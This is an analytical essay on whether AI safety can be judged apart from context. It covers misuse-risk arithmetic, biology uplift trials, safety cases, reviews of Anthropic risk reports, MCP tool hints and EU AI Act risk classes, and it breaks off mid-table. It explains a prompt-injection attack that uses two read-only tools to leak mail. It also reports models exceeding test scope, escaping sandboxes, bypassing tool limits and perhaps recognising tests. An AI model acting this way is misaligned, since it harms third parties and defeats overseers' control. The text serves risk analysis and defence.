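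The stronger objection to severity scales is that the distances between levels are often arbitrary. Suppose model A gives ten answers at level 1 and model B gives one at level 4, each out of 1,000. Adding up the levels gives A 10 points and B 4, so B looks safer. But if a level 4 answer does 100 times as much damage as a level 1 answer, weighting by damage gives A 10 points and B 100, so A looks safer. The level numbers alone don't show which calculation is right.

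Yu and colleagues asked experts to choose the weights for their test on teenagers. A case at the second-highest of four levels counted 0.4 times as much as one at the highest, and a case at the third-highest counted 0.1 times as much. Using expert weights is better than assuming equal steps between levels, though other experts might choose different weights.

Money is a natural unit for severity, but using it does not remove the difficulty of measuring severity. Yu and colleagues estimated what copyright violations might cost a small chatbot service each year. The service receives 3.65 million requests a year, 1% of which try to get around its safeguards. The model fails in 0.6% of those cases, and 0.2% of the failures lead to a legal claim, which gives about 0.44 claims a year. At a typical award of $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000, which they round to $10,000.

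But a few very large awards pull the average far above the typical one. They put the upper end of the usual range at $2.9 million. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve, the average award is about 13 times the typical one, and the expected cost is closer to $180,000. An estimate based on typical harm can therefore be much too low when the worst cases are rare but extreme, as they are for many other AI risks.

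Test developers can avoid arbitrary weights simply by publishing the number of answers at each level, so that readers can apply their own. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI mental health counselling, grades conversations from 1 to 5 for clinical severity but counts any score of 2 or more as a failure in its main result. Two models with the same failure rate could differ greatly in how many of their conversations reached 5.

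### Finer scores that still ignore the user

A graded score can ignore context just as much as a two-way label does. If FlexGuard gave the diet plan a score of 15, the plan would pass under the strict, moderate and loose settings. A company could block it by lowering the cut-off to 10, but this would also block many harmless answers for all users, and a user with anorexia might still receive a different diet plan that scored 8.

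*Safe for Whom?* used the same seven-point severity scale whether or not the judge saw a user's profile. When the judge did see the profile, the question about likelihood referred to that particular user. Advice that requires savings, for example, should get a worse rating for someone who has none.

Adding context to the judge's instructions is not always enough, because the judge may ignore it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as safety judges. Explaining slang and events too recent for the models to know did help, raising the judges' average F1 by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Irrelevant explanations made little difference, as they should.

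The judges adapted much less when the researchers changed the definition of safety, for instance by declaring sexual content acceptable or by treating even neutral information on sensitive topics as unsafe. They mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training. This matters because the right rules vary. A news organisation needs accurate descriptions of violence, and a request about alcohol that is ordinary in one country may be unacceptable in another.

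A company with unusual rules therefore can't assume that a judge follows them just because they are in its instructions. The company should first test the judge on examples that people have labelled under those rules, including pairs in which the same answer is acceptable for one user and harmful for another.

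## Can an AI model be called safe without saying who uses it and how?

A company that puts a chatbot into one product knows roughly who will use it and can test its safety judge on examples from those users. The developer of a general-purpose model has to decide whether to release it before anyone knows most of its uses. That decision would be much easier if a model could be safe regardless of how people used it.

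### Facts the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that this is almost never possible for misuse. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. To prevent misuse by itself, a model would have to help with harmless requests and refuse harmful ones.
2. Often the two requests are identical, and the fact that makes one of them harmful lies outside the conversation.
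3. Someone who plans to do harm can keep that fact from the model.
4. The model must therefore treat both requests the same way, so it either helps some criminals or turns away many honest people.

They conclude that asking whether a model is safe is meaningless without specifying a context. Their clearest example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, but so might an honest one. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. Disinformation poses a similar problem, because a model that refused to write anything false would still summarise a true news story, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards.

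The second premise applies better to a chatbot that supplies one piece of a plan than to an AI agent that carries out the whole plan. An agent that writes the email, builds the attachment and copies the stolen files has most of the information it would need to recognise a crime.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions to their rule. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, and they think the same is true of memorised copyrighted text. They originally also listed sexual images made without the subject's consent, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the subject consented. They now treat these images as an example of their rule, though they accept that refusing to produce any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off.

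That concession weakens their conclusion more than they admit, because it means developers can sometimes make a model safer without any information about the user, as long as refusing everybody does little enough harm.

### When one answer suits every user

Let q be the share of people making a certain request who intend harm, H the harm that the model's help adds in each such case, and B the benefit to each honest user. If the model cannot tell these people apart, refusing all of them is better than helping all of them when

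q × H > (1 − q) × B.

Suppose one in 10,000 requests for a business email comes from a scammer, and each scam does 100 times as much harm as an honest email does good. The expected harm is then about 1% of the expected benefit, so the model should write the emails. Now suppose one in 10,000 people who ask how to make a virus more dangerous intends to use it, and the expected harm from each of them is a million times the benefit of helping an honest user. The expected harm is then about 100 times the expected benefit, so the model should refuse. The model has no more information about the second group of users than about the first, but the greater potential harm is enough to justify refusing.

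This supports *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (O'Keefe, 2024), a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about emails, homework and most other everyday requests, where each misuse does modest harm and many users are honest, but O'Keefe is right about help that hardly anyone needs and that a few people could use to cause a catastrophe.

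The two sides disagree less than you would expect from their titles. Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse has some use, but they mainly want developers to stop relying on it. Other defenses, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites, work against phishing whether a person or an AI model wrote the message.

They also want developers to assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other technology, so H in the formula counts only added harm. If a library book gives the same instructions as a model, H may be close to zero even when the instructions are dangerous. In 2024, they and their colleagues judged that openly available models added little risk by automatically finding security flaws, but added substantial risk by producing sexual images of people without their consent.

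Such findings go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A 2024 estimate of marginal risk is of little use for such a model.

### Before and after a use is known

Safety engineers have long had a similar problem with parts sold for many different machines. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the assessment of a general model "upstream" safety and the assessment of a product in its place of use "downstream" safety. For example, a humanoid robot needs limits on its force in a care home, but in a factory it may matter more that maintenance staff can switch off its autonomy.

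Carmakers have a standard that lets them analyse a component before they know where it will go. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for an electric motor. One vehicle may have a motor on each wheel and another a single motor on the rear axle, and the engineer has to consider every arrangement. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

They also point out that attacks on models' safeguards succeed tens of percent of the time in some tests, while engineers of dangerous machinery may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million hours. Whether that attack success rate is acceptable depends on what a successful attack would let someone do.

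McDermid and colleagues still see a use for upstream tests. A maritime regulator can judge whether an AI system plans ships' voyages safely, but it has neither the powers nor the staff to consider whether the same model could help someone build a weapon. They suggest that national AI regulators take on such wider risks and tell the regulators of particular industries what they learn about models' failures. This division seems sensible, because otherwise no regulator would be responsible for a danger that is serious in almost any setting.

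### Harm that starts with the model

The argument from missing context hardly applies when a model does harm nobody asked for, since no user is hiding anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes such a case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

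OpenAI had a similar incident in its own cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

A tendency to exceed instructions is a property of the model in a way that writing phishing emails is not, but the setting still determined how much harm that tendency could do. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then, and the model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on models for general release. On a sealed network, the same nine runs could not have reached anyone outside it.

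### Trials with novices and experts

Narayanan and Kapoor's case about biology depends partly on the claim that would-be bioterrorists can already find the information online, and that the hard part is the laboratory work. Researchers have since tested how much models help with finding the information and with the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of novices doing this kind of laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people attempted a series of procedures relevant to virus research, 77 of them with language models and 76 with only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the language model group and five (6.6%) in the internet-only group completed the core series.

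The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059). In a later analysis of all the tasks together, models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

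The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate.

Models helped much more with work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9).

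Experts with only the internet had attempted four of the eight problem sets, and novices with models beat them on three of those. The models often did even better alone, so the novices evidently didn't get the most out of them. Because the experts had no models, this comparison shows how far a model can close the gap between a novice and an expert, but not whether novices or experts gain more from using one.

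An OpenAI trial from early 2024 compared 50 biologists who had doctorates with 50 students. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now very old, but the result is a reason not to assume that the least skilled user always gains most.

The two trials from 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that laboratory work is the harder obstacle, but they don't support the view that models add little to what people can find online. Developers may also have more worrying evidence than they publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company has very strong biological safeguards because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and because it has seen and blocked possible attempts at misuse.

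### Capability thresholds

No developer can run a trial for every kind of user, so the largest companies first assess what a malicious user could do with a model. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which they consider extra safeguards necessary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

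Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical for cybersecurity, and the company still released it, with stronger safeguards. Like the cancer agency's Group 1, "Critical" identifies a hazard. It does not mean "unsafe", because the size of the risk depends on who can use the ability and what obstacles they face.

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*, reported a similar policy at OpenAI that December.

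Adding safeguards before a danger is confirmed is usually the right policy when one possible mistake would do far more harm than the other. If releasing a dangerous model without the extra safeguards would do 50 times as much harm as the safeguards themselves, they are worthwhile at any chance of danger above 2%. But they also burden honest users, such as a biologist who may face refusals for years because of a danger that nobody has confirmed.

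### Safety cases and staged reviews

A threshold tells a developer when it needs safeguards, but not whether the ones it has are good enough. For that, some companies are turning to safety cases, the structured arguments that engineers already write for aircraft and nuclear plants. McDermid and colleagues describe four arguments that other researchers have proposed for advanced AI:

- Inability: the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting.
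- Control: the measures around the model would prevent one.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges that the model poses no catastrophic risk.

Only a model's inability to do harm would justify calling it safe from misuse without saying who uses it. A trustworthy model may still write an email for a scammer who hides the purpose, and control depends on safeguards that some products may lack. McDermid and colleagues doubt how strong an argument from inability can be when nobody fully understands the model. They are even more sceptical of deferring to an AI adviser's judgement that a model is safe, because an adviser trained on the same data may share the model's faults.

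In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run of a frontier model. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation when each new level of ability brings surprises.

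OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company keeps the model in a sealed environment. When staff start to use it, the company tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. After a public release, the company has to guard against misuse as well as misbehaviour, at a much larger scale. The model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next.

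Each review still ends in a yes or no, but the answer applies to a stated group of users and set of safeguards. The same model can pass review for use by staff and fail it for use by the public, and a single "safe" label could not record both results.

### Open to some users and closed to others

In the virus example, the model should refuse everyone, but only because it cannot tell users apart. A company can partly do this by checking who people are and where they work. If its checks cut the share of users who intend harm from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, q × H falls from 100B to 0.01B, and the model should help. If they cut it only to one in a million, the gains and losses cancel, so the checks have to be extremely good for the most dangerous requests.

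Several companies now offer vetted access of this kind, mostly for cybersecurity. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals who verify their identity do work that its models might otherwise refuse. In April Anthropic gave selected companies and maintainers of important software access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, but did not release the model to the public. AISI, a government evaluator, had more extreme access when it tested Mythos 5 without safeguards that ordinary customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 cannot remove.

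OpenAI argues that defenders have a brief chance to find and fix weaknesses before the ability to exploit them becomes widely available. That is a good reason to give defenders access quickly, but vetting tends to favour large organisations. A self-taught researcher or the only IT employee at a small clinic may have no way to prove their good intentions. Criminals can also steal or buy a vetted user's account, so a company has to keep monitoring how people use the model after giving them access.

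Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, it can no longer restrict access to vetted users. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and train it to stop refusing requests. The developer has no accounts to check or suspend and cannot recall the copies, so its decision to publish has to account for every future user, including the most dangerous.

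For many models, releasing the weights will be justified. If a model adds almost nothing to what criminals can already do, keeping its weights secret does little to protect anyone and deprives honest users of a useful tool. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably want developers to compare open and closed release separately for each kind of misuse. They also accept that closed models have one notable potential advantage, since a company can review an account's past requests. Hundreds of requests from one person may reveal a purpose that no single request does.

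### What "low risk" rested on

Anthropic sums up its models' catastrophic risks in a few words, such as "low" and "very low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to the post, Anthropic also raised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing that a gap in one of its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A rating can evidently be wrong for a long time while the model stays the same.

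The word "low" summarises the argument of a 186-page report. One of the report's main claims is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe hidden misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Anthropic gives four reasons for this claim, two of which, taken alone, support "unlikely", while the other two support only "somewhat unlikely".

Several weak reasons to think a model is safe can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and each reason cuts those odds to a third. Four independent reasons would bring the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. But if all four would look just as reassuring for a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test, they are worth little more than one reason, and the probability is about 25%. Safety engineers call such a shared weakness a common cause.

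A pass describes only how the model behaves in the test, so it is realistic to worry that the model may behave differently in use. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August assessment that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was "low", but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

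The agreement therefore rests largely on the models' inability to cause harm. That reasoning applies whoever the user is, but it stops holding when a more able model arrives. The same "low" rating could instead rest on good safeguards, and then it might hold for the next model but fail for a customer who switched them off.

The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report would probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

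METR's reviews of another rating, for the risk that models automate research, show that the same verdict can rest on different evidence. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original report alone, which used a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". Later evidence from other sources, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it to agree.

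By November the answer was less clear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader told only that the risk was low would not learn that the models might have crossed that threshold.

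Outsiders also can't easily check the reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. That concern is legitimate, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, but the redactions leave the public with a conclusion and little of the support for it.

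Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to do well on such tests. For now, the public mostly has to trust the judgment of whoever calls a model "low risk". Cotra wants companies and evaluators to publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators too.

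## Does a tool stay safe when a different AI agent uses it?

A model that only writes text needs a person to carry out its suggestions. An AI agent can act by itself because the software around the model gives it tools, which are functions the model can call to do things like read a file, send an email or open a web page. Developers usually release a model before they know which tools customers will connect to it, so other people have to judge whether those tools are safe.

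Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A program called a server offers tools, and a client, such as a chat app or a coding assistant, makes them available to the model. The model can then find and call them without a person choosing each one. A bookkeeper might connect one server for mail, another for the company's files and a third for the web, each written by a different author.

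### Four yes-or-no hints

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server's author can label each tool with four true-or-false hints, which the protocol's maintainers explain in a blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not change its environment | False | Skip the request for confirmation |
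| Destructive | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Warn the user first |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same details has no further effect | False | Try again after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities | True | Check the results for untrusted content |

The documentation for Nuxt, a web development framework, includes the example of a tool that deletes a user account. The tool is destructive, and it is idempotent because deleting the same account again has no further effect. Both labels are correct whether the agent deletes an old test account or the account of the company's largest customer.

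By default, a client should assume that a tool with no hints can destroy things and reach the outside world, whereas many readers of news headlines took a missing warning as a good sign. But the maintainers note that many servers have no hints and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

A hint can also be false, since a server can declare a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations* therefore warns clients never to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. In practice, according to the maintainers, most clients trust any server the user has installed, which is a weak test because installing a server shows only that someone wanted it.

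Even honest developers apply the open-world hint differently. Model Context Protocol documentation gives web search as an example of an open-world tool and memory access as an example of one that isn't. Outreach, which sells software to sales teams, marks all its tools as open-world in *Tool Annotations* because they connect to Outreach's own systems, so the hint can't help a client tell them apart. The protocol's maintainers accept that "external" may mean outside a company's network or outside a single computer, depending on where the server runs.

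### Two read-only tools

Suppose an agent has one tool that searches a user's mail and another that fetches web pages. Neither changes anything, so both can correctly have the read-only hint. The user asks the agent to summarise a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction. It tells the agent to find a confidential message and then open a page on the attacker's website, with the message included in the address. If the agent obeys, it uses the first tool to find the message and the second to request the page, which sends the message to the attacker.

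The attack works because language models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from instructions in the text they read. Access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out are a dangerous combination, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

| | Read-only | Reads private data | Brings in untrusted content | Can send data out |
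|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web page fetcher | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mail search brings in untrusted content because anyone can send the user an email, so adding just one more tool, such as one that sends mail, can complete the trifecta. The maintainers describe a similar attack in which researchers hid instructions in a calendar event's description and exploited the combination of a calendar tool and a tool that runs code.

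Outreach's documentation describes read-only tools as "safe to auto-approve". A client that applied this rule to the mail search and the page fetcher would let the whole theft happen without asking the user. IBM documentation describes a read-only, open-world tool as one that queries outside services "safely". Both companies treat a tool that changes nothing as harmless, which is reasonable for one tool in isolation but wrong for the mail search and the page fetcher together.

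Nobody could label every combination of tools by hand. With 30 tools there are 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three. But labeling each tool yes or no for each of the three properties in the trifecta would take only 90 labels, and a program could then check whether the tools in a session had all three properties between them. So the problem with the current hints is more that they describe the wrong properties for this risk than that they have only two values.

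*MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes an even simpler scheme by Tim Kellogg. A tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can do something an attacker should never be able to trigger. The agent must not mix red and blue tools. The rule is easy to program, but the page fetcher arguably belongs in both classes, so a strict version would ban it. A developer could avoid the ban by letting the tool open only a fixed list of trusted sites.

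A ban on mixing also blocks useful work, such as reading a public manual and then editing the company's code. A more lenient rule would let the agent use its tools freely until it read something untrusted, and then require a person's approval for any action that might send data out. This would work better if the client could also label each result, since a mail search may return a message from a colleague or from a stranger. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering labels on results and labels that change while the agent works.

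### Why keep simple labels?

A client can act on "true" or "false" without interpreting anything, while a person or another model would have to read a paragraph about a tool's risks. Binary labels can also be easy to test. A tester can run a supposedly read-only tool on a copy of some files and compare them before and after. If any file has changed because of the tool, the label is wrong, though passing this test many times doesn't prove that the label is right.

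If the tool runs on the user's own computer, the client can deny it permission to write. A false read-only label then causes an error instead of damage. The maintainers think developers should get guarantees from controls like this, including sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and network controls, and use hints only to inform decisions.

Labels also reduce how often an agent has to ask for approval. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, argues that without them a coding agent must either assume every tool is safe or overwhelm its user with requests. Suppose a task takes 200 calls, 170 of them to read-only tools. At ten seconds each, checking every call would take 33 minutes, while checking only the 30 calls to other tools would take five minutes. Vaughan gives an opinion without measurements, but few people would likely read the 200th request as carefully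 as the first.

Most of that saving comes from approving read-only calls automatically, which also lets the mail theft go unnoticed. A client could keep most of that saving by automatically approving these calls only while the session lacks at least one part of the trifecta. The maintainers suggest a similar rule, which would block open-world tools once a session has accessed private data.

Such rules are still uncommon. According to the maintainers, no MCP client lets users filter tools by their hints or shows the hints in its approval requests. The nearest equivalent in wide use is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users turn on. Many developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as a nuisance and rely on sandboxes instead, while large companies want more labels.

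### One sandbox, three models

A tool's risk also depends on which model calls it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran three of its models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. A file-reading tool would have had the same read-only hint with all three models.

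These rates depend on a model's disposition as well as its ability. A model may stay inside a sandbox because it can't find a way out, or because it finds one and doesn't use it. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain Mythos 5.2's low rate, since Anthropic describes it as its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Yet Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 left the sandbox about equally often, and Mythos 5 left it about twelve times as often as they did.

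Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose, so the rates don't predict how often the models would do this in ordinary work. They are more useful for comparing models. At 3.1% per scenario, the chance of at least one such action reaches 50% after about 22 scenarios. At 39%, it reaches 63% after two.

Tests of destructive actions show a similar gap. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports total failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Mythos Preview as the company's most capable frontier model at the time, so here too the more capable model failed less often.

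A model that fails less often can still cause more harm. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* points out that a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, that its methods are harder to follow, and that people are tempted to supervise it less. Opus 4.5 failed about 31 times as often as Mythos Preview. If users let Mythos Preview do more than 31 times as much unsupervised work, or if each of its failures did more than 31 times as much damage, its expected harm would be higher.

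The choice of model also affects the risk of the mail attack. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 web pages a day, one page in 10,000 contains a malicious instruction, and the model follows one in ten of those instructions. The company should expect between three and four thefts a year. If it switches to a model that follows one in 100, it should expect about one theft every three years, even though the tools and their labels are the same.

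A label could name the model it applies to, but the model may change during a task. Pogorelec reports that when Fable 5.2's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic answers it with the older Opus 4.8, and that it sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5. A label reading "tested with Fable 5.2" could therefore be wrong for the requests where a tool's safety matters most, unless the tester had also tested the tool with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

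### Cutting off the live internet

The setting can be mislabelled too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. It later searched about 481 million and found no others as severe.

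Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports other problems that arose in ordinary work. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but the link-shortening example shows how an outside service that seems harmless can let an agent bypass a restriction on a tool.

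Developers responded mainly by changing the setting:

- Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures, as the Korean summary *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026) explains.
- The UK AI Security Institute stopped providing internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic.
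- OpenAI ended internet access for frontier models during training, according to Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

These are sensible precautions, but the configuration error shows that "no internet access" is also a label that someone has to check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI concluded isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and now monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

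Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by specifying the permitted targets, actions and network limits in each task. It also recognises that people give agents vague tasks every day, so better test instructions would not solve the problem for customers.

Sealed tests also have a drawback. Without the internet, they can only imitate the real websites where customers want agents to book flights and fill in forms. If a developer never reconnects its agents to the internet under close supervision before release, the first evidence of how they treat real websites will come from customers' use.

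## Do legal risk classes for AI follow the risk?

Developers of AI tools choose their own labels, and a wrong label may have no legal consequences. Under the European Union's AI Act, however, a system's risk class determines whether a company may sell it and what the company must do first. The dates below come from the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

| Group | Examples | Consequence | Applies from |
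|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Manipulating people with subliminal techniques | Ban | February 2, 2025 |
| High-risk | Ranking job applicants; controlling a lift's doors | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other duties | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots; image generators | Providers must tell people that they are dealing with AI, or mark its output | August 2, 2026, with a later date for some older systems |
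| Everything else | Spam filters | No specific duties | – |

The groups can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and also has to disclose that it is an AI.

A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. It can be a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift, or a safety component of one. It can also have a use that appears on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment, policing, migration and access to essential services.

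### Classes based on intended use

A system's class depends on the purpose intended by its provider, the company that develops and markets it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this purpose includes the context of use described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Act's classes are therefore conditional labels. *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, a study of German startups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, gives the example of document-analysis software, which may be high-risk in a personnel department and low-risk in marketing. Software that plans shifts may be low-risk if it uses only the expected number of customers, but high-risk if it uses employees' personal characteristics.

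Many AI assistants have no single purpose. If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. If the provider clearly excludes them, an employer who still uses the assistant to rank applicants may take on the provider's duties. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but two equally capable assistants can be in different classes because of how their providers describe them.

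The high-risk label doesn't separate larger risks from smaller ones within a listed use. Suppose a tool for ranking applicants overlooks one suitable person in 100. A bakery with 50 suitable applicants a year would miss one every two years, while a national job platform with a million would miss 10,000 a year. Both tools are in the same high-risk class, though the duties can reflect some of this difference because each provider has to assess its own system's risks.

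The Act includes a much finer test. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reprints the amended law, sets out the factors that the Commission must consider before adding a use to the high-risk list. They include how many people the use could affect, how vulnerable those people are, and how reversible the harm would be. But the Commission applies these factors to a whole category of uses, and a company cannot use them to argue that its own tool belongs in a lower class.

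Some risky uses are not on the list. A chatbot sold for diet advice could harm a teenager with anorexia, but unless it counts as a medical device, it may only have to disclose that it is an AI.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have a listed use but little influence on decisions. A provider first checks whether the system profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance, health or reliability. If it does, no exemption is possible. Otherwise, the system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

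- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text.
- It looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions, such as a teacher's grades, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

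Two recruitment tools from the Commission's draft fall on opposite sides of the line.

| Step | Tool that organises CVs in a searchable database | Tool that scores applicants and lists the "top 5" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the use on the list? | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment |
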